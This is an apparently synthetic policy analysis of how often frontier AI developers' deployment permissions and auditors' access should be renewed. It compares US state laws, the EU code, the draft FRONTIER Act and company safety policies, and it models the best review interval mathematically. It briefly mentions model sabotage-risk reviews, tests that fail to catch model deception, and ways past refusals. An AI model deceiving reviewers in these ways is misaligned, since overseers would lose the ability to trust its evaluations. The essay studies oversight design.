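# How often auditors and regulators should renew access and deployment permissions for frontier AI developers

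## Who grants permission to whom, and what a period consists of

A permission period is how long a developer may develop or deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) model before it must renew the regulator's permission. An access term is how long an outside auditor may use a developer's systems, staff and documents. A shorter period or term gives whoever decides on renewal fresher information and an earlier chance to correct a mistake. It also requires more review work and puts pressure on anyone who has invested in the arrangement whenever renewal approaches.

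### The developer, the regulator and the auditor

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, or extend them substantially. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the group changes as the technology advances. It currently includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer wants to release early and hold its place in the market, but it also wants to avoid a disaster. These aims conflict near a launch date, when safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off too soon (Brundage et al., 2026).

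A developer knows more than anyone else about its own model, including how it was trained, what the internal tests found, and which safeguards are switched on, but it does not know everything. One central point of *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) adds that even leading developers find new capabilities and safety problems after release. An honest application for permission would therefore still be incomplete, which is a reason to review the permission after granting it, whether or not anyone suspects the applicant.

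The regulator is a public body that wants to prevent serious harm without holding back a useful industry. It starts at a disadvantage in expertise. Smith, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, observes that machine learning expertise sits mostly in companies and universities and is scarce in the US federal government. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator lacking expertise is more vulnerable to capture, where it comes to serve the firms it oversees.

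An outside auditor checks a developer's safety and security claims against evidence that the public cannot see, as the evaluation organisation METR did when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues place that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides. It could rule out that the company had deceived it about something important only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. An auditor wants to reach correct findings, to be known for doing so, and to be given access again. An auditor that has seen several firms can compare them in a way that none of the firms can.

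A government can do this work itself, and British and American government institutes have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless prefer private auditors under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with the industry, and that a separate body of auditors keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. The state would set minimum standards, punish negligent audits and accredit auditors, who would then also hold a permission that can be withdrawn.

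### Two relationships that run in opposite directions

In the first relationship, the regulator grants a permission that the developer depends on. The permission can cover more than the release of a model. Smith sketches a scheme in which Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers.

Licensing for frontier AI became a serious proposal in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues outlined a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. A developer would keep its licence as long as it showed that it met safety standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework the same year, and Smith then argued for tying licences to regular evaluations. American states have since preferred registration, published safety frameworks,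 incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

A developer can depend on a government's permission even where no licence exists. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then held its GPT-5.6 models to a limited preview at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), interprets these events as licensing in practice. The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, and one export control action and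 one request are weak evidence of a system, but they do show that developers can depend on the government's permission. They also show how such permission works without written terms. Transformer's commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The administration's own framework for such releases was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, so an outsider could not tell how long a clearance lasted or what would end it.

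In the second relationship, the developer grants access to the auditor that is checking it. Brundage and colleagues surveyed this practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Each assessment covered a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting the assessors back in. Evaluators relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The developer being assessed therefore sets the access term, both for visiting auditors and for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer with access like that of its own staff.

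A regulator can link the two permissions by making the auditor's access a condition of the developer's permission to deploy. A developer that shuts the auditor out then risks losing permission to deploy. But if deployment permission comes up for renewal every few months, every audit finding arrives shortly before a decision worth a great deal of money, which gives the developer more reason to pressure the auditor.

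### Principals and agents

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and knows more than the principal about the work. A mechanic, for example, is the agent of a car owner. There are three such links between the public and a frontier developer.

| Link | Principal | Agent | What the agent knows better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public to regulator | The public | The regulator | How hard it looked before granting a permission |
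| Regulator to auditor | The regulator | The auditor | What its tests covered and what it left out |
| Auditor to developer | The auditor, standing in for the regulator | The developer | How the model behaves, what internal tests found, what has changed since the last visit |

A developer that builds a model for profit is the public's agent in only one part of its work, which is keeping the model safe for people who have no way to check its safety. In the rest of its work it is the agent of its shareholders, who may want something else.

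The contract between auditor and developer can also reverse the last link. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A developer that hires its auditor is the auditor's client, and so its principal in the commercial sense, but the auditor is supposed to check the developer for somebody else. The auditor then serves two principals who may want different reports.

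At every link, the principal faces two kinds of ignorance. One comes from hidden action, which means that the agent does something, or fails to do it, where the principal cannot see. Suppose a developer promises to spend two weeks trying to get its model to carry out a cyberattack, but its team tries for only one afternoon and reports that the model failed. The regulator cannot tell this report from one based on two weeks of honest effort.

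Hidden information means that the agent knows a relevant fact that the principal does not. Suppose the developer's engineers learn, before they apply for permission, that a simple rewording gets the model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. The application describes the refusals but omits the rewording. The team may have tested the model thoroughly, but the regulator still makes its decision with a false belief about how reliably the model refuses.

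The distinction between hidden action and concealed facts affects when the regulator needs to act. A developer can reduce its effort the day after the regulator grants a permission, so guarding against hidden action requires checks while the permission runs. A concealed fact may already exist when the developer applies, so the regulator needs a way to make the developer disclose it before the regulator decides. More frequent checks help less if the inspectors do not know what to ask for. The two problems also interact, since a developer that tests carelessly may have no bad result to conceal.

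Hold-up means using a renewal or renegotiation to extract concessions from a party whose investment can no longer be recovered. It can arise even when both sides know all the facts. A hypothetical developer spends $90 million on safeguards, staff and customer support for one model, all of it worthless if the permission ends. It expects the model to earn $5 million a month above running costs for three years, or $180 million in total. Before spending anything, the developer would refuse a permission whose conditions cost more than $90 million, because it would lose money overall. Once the $90 million is spent, with the $180 million still to come, it would accept conditions costing up to $180 million rather than give up the model.

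A developer that invests $I$ to earn income $R$ will concede at most $R - I$ before it invests but up to $R$ afterwards, because it can no longer get $I$ back. A developer that expects this will invest less, or insist on a longer period before investing.

A demand made at renewal is suspect as hold-up if it rests on no new finding and the developer would have refused it at the outset. If the regulator asks for a new safeguard because a review found a new danger, the renewal is working as intended, however much the developer has already spent. The Center for American Progress worries about a hypothetical case similar to hold-up, in which an administration secretly dictates what a model may say as a condition of its release.

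Auditors also face hold-up. If an auditor has hired ten specialists and built test software for a single developer's systems, it has little use for either if that developer declines to extend the access term. The developer can therefore put pressure on the auditor without making a threat, for example by asking it to soften a paragraph of the report a week before the contract ends.

### Five choices inside one period

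"Annual licence" can mean a licence that expires every year, or a licence with a yearly inspection, and these are different things. Someone who sets the terms of a permission has five separate choices to make:

1. The permission period: how long the developer may go on before it needs a new decision.
2. The review interval: the time between two checks, which may be much shorter than the permission period.
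3. Notice: how much warning the developer gets before a check, from several weeks to none.
4. Triggers: the events, such as a serious incident or a large gain in capability, that start a review before the next scheduled date.
5. The renewal default: whether the permission lapses or continues if the period ends and nobody has decided.

Proposals often settle some of these and leave the others open. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly. This covers review intervals and triggers but not the permission period, so a regulator could attach the same checks to a permission of six months or five years. They also recommend that an audit finding expire once its key assumptions no longer hold. A finding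 can therefore expire while the permission based on it continues, and the permission's terms have to cover that case.

The permission period can differ from the review interval. A hypothetical developer could hold a three-year permission with monthly reviews, or a one-month permission that lapses unless the regulator renews it. Inspectors would visit about 36 times in three years under either arrangement, and if they ran the same tests, the regulator would learn the same things.

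Under the three-year permission, the developer can keep operating unless the regulator finds one of the grounds for suspension listed in the permission and acts on it. Under the one-month permission, the regulator must decide to renew 35 times for the developer to operate for the same three years. A regulator that is undecided, short of staff or annoyed can end the permission by doing nothing. At $5 million a month, the developer needs 18 months, and so 17 renewals, to earn back its $90 million. Even if each renewal has an independent 98 per cent chance, the chance of getting all 17 is $0.98^{17}$, or about 71 per cent, and the chance of lasting the full three years is about 49 per cent.

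The one-month permission still has an advantage. If a danger appears that is not among the listed grounds for suspension, the regulator can stop the model within weeks without proving a breach. Under the three-year permission, it might have to negotiate, go to court or wait. The value of that freedom depends on how often frontier models produce dangers that the drafters did not foresee, and Anderljung and colleagues give reasons to expect some.

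The remaining choices can shrink the contrast or reverse it. If the one-month permission continues unless the regulator acts, the developer is nearly as secure as if the permission had no end date. If the regulator can suspend the three-year permission at any monthly review for any reason, the developer has hardly more security than with the one-month permission. Advance notice affects what inspectors find. A developer with three weeks' warning of every monthly visit spends most of the year preparing for one, and the inspectors may never see an ordinary working day. Unless serious incidents trigger an extra check, an incident two days after a check can wait four weeks for the next one under either arrangement.

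## The review and permission periods now in force for frontier AI

As of early December 2026, frontier developers have many reporting deadlines but few dates on which a permission expires. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act and the first duties under Illinois's SB 315 do not take effect until 1 January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year later. US federal officials have reviewed models before release, but no statute sets how often they do so or how long a clearance lasts.

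### Yearly audits and quarterly summaries in the states

The three state laws are very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits in Illinois (DLA Piper, 2026). Each requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework, a written set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model and send state officials its risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. No official has to approve any of these documents before the model goes on sale.

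Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not give the state power to suspend a model.

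New York keeps the yearly framework review and the report at release. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with the state.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies SB 315 as the only one of the three laws to require an independent audit.

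The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises without taking notes. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not set how long an auditor's access lasts, so a developer could hire the same firm every year or a different one.

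An incident or a new model does not bring the next audit forward. Suppose an auditor finishes in February 2028 and the developer releases a far more capable model in April. The developer must publish a transparency report in April and disclose in it how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessment. But the next audit can wait until 2029. The Act does not define "annually". If it means once in each calendar year, a developer could commission audits 23 months apart, in January 2028 and December 2029.

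Developers must report incidents to the state separately, within 72 hours in most cases and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But the definition of an incident has gaps. For example, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so copying an entire frontier model would not start the 72-hour deadline until someone was harmed.

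A bad audit does not prevent the developer from deploying a model, but the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, within limits set by the Act. The Attorney General can then sue over a failure to follow the framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the Act's revenue threshold of $500 million, a first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

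SB 315 also requires an annual renewal, but it is closer to registering a company than to renewing permission for a model. From January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The developer must renew the statement every year, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information in the statement changes materially. The Act requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and sets no safety test for renewal. A developer that lets its statement lapse faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

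### Europe's six-month reports and expiring certificates

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. A signatory assesses its own framework at least every 12 months. It also gives the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable.

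For its most capable models, the signatory updates that report at least every six months. It can skip an update if, for instance, the model has not changed or it will release a more capable one within a month. It must update early if it has reason to believe the original justification no longer holds, perhaps because of a serious incident or because new tools have made the model more capable. If the signatory plans such a change, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. Deadlines for first reports of serious incidents run from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

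METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. This requirement, which has no equivalent in the Illinois audit, gives both the developer and the AI Office a capability level to watch for between scheduled reports.

The AI Office does not have to approve a Model Report before release, and the developer's right to sell the model does not expire as the report ages. The Commission has to act to end that right. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

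Article 44 of the AI Act sets expiry dates, but for a different class of product. It covers the certificates that notified bodies (assessors authorised by a member state) issue for certain high-risk AI systems. A certificate lasts for the period stated on it, up to five years for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and up to four years for systems in the Act's separate list of sensitive uses. If the provider asks, the notified body can extend the certificate, subject to the same limits, but only after a new assessment. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it suspends, restricts or withdraws the certificate unless the provider fixes the fault by a set deadline. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if its certificate has not expired.

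The two maximum periods suit products that change slowly. Many providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own systems and never need a certificate, and a frontier model sold as a general-purpose model doesn't need one either. A company that builds the model into a medical device might need a certificate for the device, but that certificate could expire while the underlying model remained on sale everywhere else.

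### Pre-release review in Washington

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. President Trump's executive order followed in June. Mollenkamp, reporting for CQ-Roll Call, described it as establishing voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is the government's main point of contact for testing commercial models. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and has no statutory power to block a release. But the department has other powers, including the export controls that ended public access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June.

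The limited preview of GPT-5.6 began two weeks later, on 26 June, with a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The restriction had lasted 12 days. The administration reportedly completed its unpublished framework for such reviews in early August.

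The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step in this sequence creates a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together amount to one. The administration decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the company could release it to everyone, as a licensing authority would. The Center also argues that the action against Anthropic changed the meaning of every later request, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer. It accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too.

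The government calls its framework voluntary and can cite the June order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing. That disclaimer limits only what the relevant section of the order authorises. Export control law gives the government separate powers, so a developer still has reason to fear refusing a request even if the disclaimer is accurate. However, no published rule required OpenAI to wait for clearance. The company might have released the model on 26 June without penalty, but this is untested because it complied.

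Under either description, the sequence produced no permission period, because officials decided on each model separately. A developer planning its next release could infer from these cases that a review might take a couple of weeks, but two cases are too few to base a schedule on.

### The FRONTIER Act's limits on government orders

A bill in Congress would replace this improvisation with fixed periods. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill is now under revision, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the sponsors had not released the new text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports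 that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January, it must start again.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo an annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, to check whether they follow their own frameworks. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it, so the bill adds another review for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

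The verifier would decide how often to report based on the risk, but would have to report at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on the response. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would have to send its own report to a new under secretary at the Department of Commerce.

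The July bill is also more specific than SB 315 about early reviews. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model. Unauthorised access to model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. A verifier that concluded one of its earlier favourable findings was no longer valid would have seven days to report this to the developer and the under secretary.

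The verifiers would also need a licence from the Department of Commerce. The bill sets no expiry date for the licence, but the under secretary could revoke it on grounds that include a loss of independence and technological change that makes the verifier's methods obsolete. The department could presumably add a fixed term when it writes the licensing rules. Two California bills introduced in 2025 also concern who may do this work. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency.

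Developers would file a disclosure statement every year, as in Illinois. The penalty for operating without one would be $10,000 a day, ten times the Illinois figure, and a court could order the developer to comply. This bill, too, sets no safety test for renewal.

The bill's most unusual time limits apply to the government. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could provisionally order the developer to suspend or restrict it. If the developer requested a hearing within ten days, the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire after 45 days or a week after that decision, whichever came first. To keep the suspension or restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, with a written finding, before the provisional one expired. The final order would last 90 days.

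A suspension could therefore run for up to $45 + 90 = 135$ days before the Secretary had to renew it. Each renewal could last no more than 90 days and would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the Secretary did nothing, the order would lapse and the developer could resume. The Secretary could not prevent a lapse by issuing successive provisional orders unless the facts had changed materially.

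This is the opposite of a short licence, which stops the developer if no one renews it. The bill's default protects a developer from indefinite suspension, but a dangerous model could return because an official missed a deadline. Defying an order while it is in force would carry penalties of up to $10 million for each day of violation and, for a person who violates it wilfully, up to ten years in prison.

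The procedure would also be the only lawful way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Department of Commerce used export controls for that reason, as it might have done in June, a court could declare the action unenforceable. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, could argue that the procedure did not apply.

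The July version of the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets. The revised bill, which Trahan summarized on 19 November, would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reports. If the revised bill keeps the July version's audit interval, large developers under both laws would face an annual compliance audit in either case. The choice between the two versions matters more for the reports that the federal bill handles differently, and for who can sue when a developer fails to deliver them.

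### Intervals that companies set for themselves

Developers began setting their own review intervals before any of these laws took effect. METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Nine of the policies covered when or how often the company would evaluate its models, typically during training and before and after deployment. All twelve provided for updates to the policy itself.

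Several companies have combined a calendar interval with a capability trigger. Naver, the South Korean internet company, committed to evaluating its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute measures training effort by counting both the computing power used and improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's policy at the time of METR's count called for an evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements following the main training run.

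Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The new version relies on risk reports published every three to six months. The shortest interval matches California's quarterly summaries, and the longest matches the EU's Model Report updates. A company can make such a change without approval, provided it publishes the new framework and its reasons where the law requires. A regulator that relies on a company's own schedule therefore needs to know whether that schedule has changed since the last review.

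METR counted nine company policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. On paper, this is a stronger response to a bad evaluation than anything in the three state laws, which rely on fines, but each company decides whether its own conditions have been met. SB 53 gives these commitments some legal force because a developer can be penalized for breaking its published framework, though the developer still writes that framework.

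### Reporting deadlines and expiry dates compared

Most of these rules set how often a developer must report, and let its permission continue between reports. A developer that misses a report can be fined, and a troubling report can lead an official to investigate, but the model stays in use unless someone takes further action. The main exception is Article 44, under which a certificate expires unless a notified body extends it, but it covers high-risk systems rather than frontier models as such. The annual disclosure statements in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also expire, but a developer can renew them without showing that its model is safe.

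| Rule and status | Who reviews | Regular interval | What starts an early report or review | If the review goes badly | Does a permission expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | The developer; state officials receive its reports | Framework yearly; internal-use risks every 3 months | New or modified model; serious incident | Fine for a violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer; state officials receive its reports | Framework yearly | New or modified model; serious incident | Fine for a violation | No safety approval to renew |
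| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditor | Audit yearly; internal-use risks every 3 months | Incident or new model starts a report, but no early audit | Published findings; fine for a violation | Only the yearly disclosure statement |
| EU Code of Practice, in use | The developer; AI Office receives its reports | Framework every 12 months; Model Report every 6 months | Serious incident; change that undermines the risk case | Commission can fine or restrict under the AI Act | No |
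| EU AI Act, Article 44, for certain high-risk systems | Notified body | Certificate for up to 4 or 5 years | Substantial modification; failure to meet requirements | Suspension, restriction or withdrawal | Yes, unless the body extends it |
| FRONTIER Act, July version of the bill | Auditor; licensed verifier for the biggest developers | Audit yearly; verifier's report at least every 6 months | Order from the under secretary; finding no longer valid | Fine; emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | Only the yearly disclosure statement; emergency orders also lapse |
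| US pre-release review, 2026 practice | Federal agencies, including CAISI | None published | Planned release of a highly capable model | Limited release or export controls | No published term |
| Company safety policies, voluntary | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Often 3 to 6 months | Large increase in compute or capability | The company may halt its own work | No |

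## Setting the review interval by how fast findings go out of date

Most current rules require a report or an audit every three, six or twelve months. The best interval depends on what a review costs, how often something important changes, and how much harm a change does before anyone notices it.

### A formula for the interval

Let $T$ be the number of years between reviews and $c$ the cost of one review, including the developer's staff time. Let $\lambda$ be the number of material changes a year, meaning changes that make an earlier finding wrong, such as the discovery of a new way past a model's safeguards. Each change does harm at a rate of $h$ a year until the next review finds it and the developer fixes it.

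A regulator that reviews every $T$ years pays for $1/T$ reviews a year, at a cost of $c/T$. A change can arrive at any moment between two reviews, so on average it lasts half an interval before a review finds it, and does harm worth $hT/2$. With $\lambda$ changes a year, the total yearly cost is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}.$$

A shorter interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to $T$ is zero, which means $-c/T^2 + \lambda h/2 = 0$, or

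$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $2 million, four material changes arrive each year, and each does harm at a rate of $4 million a year until a review finds it. The best interval is $\sqrt{4/16}$, or half a year. The regulator and developer then spend $4 million a year on reviews, and the public suffers $4 million a year in undetected harm. If 16 changes arrive each year, the best interval falls to $\sqrt{4/64}$, or three months, so because of the square root, four times as many changes call for only twice as many reviews.

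The regulator doesn't need to know these numbers precisely. With four changes a year, reviewing every three months or every twelve months costs $10 million a year in total, 25 per cent more than the best interval. Larger mistakes cost more. With 16 changes a year, yearly reviews cost $34 million a year in total, compared with $16 million for quarterly reviews.

### Missed problems, rare disasters and scarce reviewers

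In the formula, a review finds every problem, but real reviews miss some. If each review has an independent chance $p$ of finding a given problem, the average wait rises from $T/2$ to $T(1/p - 1/2)$. With four changes a year and a 50 per cent chance of detection, the best interval falls from six months to about three and a half months, and the total cost rises from $8 million a year to almost $14 million.

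More frequent reviews may still be the wrong response. Suppose a review costing $4 million would find everything. The best interval would then be eight and a half months and the total cost about $11 million, so the regulator would do better with fewer, deeper reviews. The case for deeper reviews is stronger if successive reviews tend to miss the same problems, since a test that cannot detect a certain kind of deception in March will probably not detect it in June either.

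Catastrophic harm is a bigger problem for the formula. Suppose each undetected change also carries a one in a thousand chance per year of a disaster costing $100 billion. That adds $100 million a year to $h$, and the best interval falls from six months to about five weeks. The interval now depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Some disasters could happen within days of a release, and a later review can't undo them, so the regulator has to look for those dangers before the release.

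The formula also assumes there are enough reviewers. If a review takes one team two months, two teams can review five developers every six months, but quarterly reviews would need four teams. US bank regulators lengthened the time between full examinations in the early and mid-1980s to reduce their staffs (Hirtle and Lopez, 1999, *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, later concluded that the cuts had made it harder to detect problems early enough to correct them.

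Congress responded in 1991 by requiring yearly examinations for most commercial banks, which left the agencies with a backlog to clear. Of the 8,324 full examinations in Hirtle and Lopez's data for 1992, 1,029 were at banks that had gone more than four years without one.

### The value of being able to withdraw permission

A review is worth more if the regulator can act on what it learns. Consider a hypothetical regulator deciding whether to permit a model for a year, divided into two six-month periods. It believes the model is safe with probability 0.8, in which case the public gains $50 million per period. With probability 0.2 the model is dangerous and the public loses $150 million per period. The expected gain per period, in millions of dollars, is

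$$0.8 \times 50 - 0.2 \times 150 = 10,$$

so a permission that the regulator cannot withdraw is worth $20 million over the year.

Now suppose that a review after six months of use will show whether the model is dangerous, and that the regulator can withdraw the permission if it is. The first period is still worth $10 million. The second is worth $40 million (0.8 × $50 million), because the regulator no longer permits the dangerous model. The total is $50 million, less the cost of the review. The power to withdraw therefore has an option value of $30 million, which is the expected loss it avoids in the second period.

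The power to withdraw permission can also change the initial decision. If a dangerous model would cost the public $250 million per period, each period has an expected loss of $10 million. A regulator that could never withdraw permission should therefore refuse it, but one that can should grant it, because it expects to lose $10 million in the first period and gain $40 million in the second. A developer with an unfamiliar kind of model may therefore want the regulator to have this power, because the regulator might otherwise refuse permission.

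The value of withdrawal in this example depends on the regulator learning something. If the review detects a dangerous model only half the time, that value falls from $30 million to $15 million, and if six months of use reveal nothing, it falls to zero.

Withdrawing a permission must also be able to stop the harm. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that for irreversible decisions, control exists only if someone can prevent or limit the decision beforehand. A developer that publishes its model's weights, for example, cannot retrieve copies that others have made. A regulator considering such a release should treat it as permanent, valuing it at $20 million in the first version of the example and refusing it in the second.

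A long permission is as valuable as a six-month one if it is reviewed every six months and can actually be withdrawn. This calculation leaves out what the developer has spent because it expected to operate for longer, which matters a great deal when choosing the permission period.

### Estimating the rate of change

Bank examination records can be used to measure how quickly a reviewer's findings go out of date. American examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest), based partly on what they learn on site about its troubled loans and internal controls. Hirtle and Lopez used ratings from 1989 to 1995 to measure how long the private information in an old rating still helped describe the bank's current condition, beyond what its regular financial reports showed.

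Hirtle and Lopez found that the private information from bank examinations became useless after six to twelve quarters, or one and a half to three years. It aged faster when the whole industry was in difficulty and at banks already in trouble. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* gives the range for low-rated banks as roughly three to six quarters. Because the old findings have no value left by then, Hirtle and Lopez treat these figures as an upper limit and consider yearly examinations reasonable.

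The results also depend on what a supervisor wants to know. Hirtle and Lopez cite earlier work by Cole and Gunther, in which a model using public financial data predicted bank failures better than the examiners' rating did once the rating was more than one or two quarters old. As audits accumulate, a regulator of AI developers could run a similar test by checking whether last year's audit findings improve predictions of this year's findings beyond what automatic monitoring data allows. With so few developers, the regulator would need many findings from each audit to learn much.

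Until then, the regulator has to estimate $\lambda$ from how quickly the models change. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR measured the length of tasks that models complete half the time, counted as the time a skilled person would need. This length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about four times a year. METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the doubling time may be somewhat longer. A doubling does not always make an old finding wrong, but it might if the finding was that a model could not carry out a long cyberattack.

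New models arrive at a similar rate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure from the research group Epoch AI of one major release about every 110 days, or 3.3 a year. The gap can be shorter. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and had released Fable 5 by 12 June. A developer that kept releasing an important model every two months would release six a year.

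These figures put $\lambda$ somewhere between three and six a year if only a new model or a large gain in capability counts as a material change. With the same illustrative costs, the best interval is between about five and seven months, close to the six-month reports in the European code and the FRONTIER Act. A broader definition would shorten the interval, because developers also alter safeguards, attach new tools and retrain released models, and outsiders discover new ways to get past refusals. If such events brought the total to 16 material changes a year, the best interval would be three months.

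Growth in computing power suggests that findings go out of date more slowly. Gomez and colleagues, again citing Epoch, report that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a review triggered by a fourfold increase would happen only every ten to twelve months. Effective compute would reach a fourfold increase sooner, but a regulator that relied on compute alone could still miss several releases, so it would also need a calendar limit, as in Anthropic's earlier policy.

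### Different intervals for different parts of a developer

One review interval cannot suit everything an auditor examines, because a company may keep the same safety committee for years while changing a model's safeguards every week. Brundage and colleagues therefore vary the timing of checks by subject, and suggest a deep assessment of governance and safety culture once or twice a year.

Gomez and colleagues reach a similar view of internal audit, in which a team inside the company examines its controls and reports to the board. They expect findings about governance to last longest, followed by findings about the technical systems around a model, such as access controls and activity logs. They expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to manipulate models. They also rate tests of the model itself as the most expensive and the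 most likely to delay a release. These ratings are qualitative judgements.

| What the auditor examines | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost of a full review | Suitable timing |
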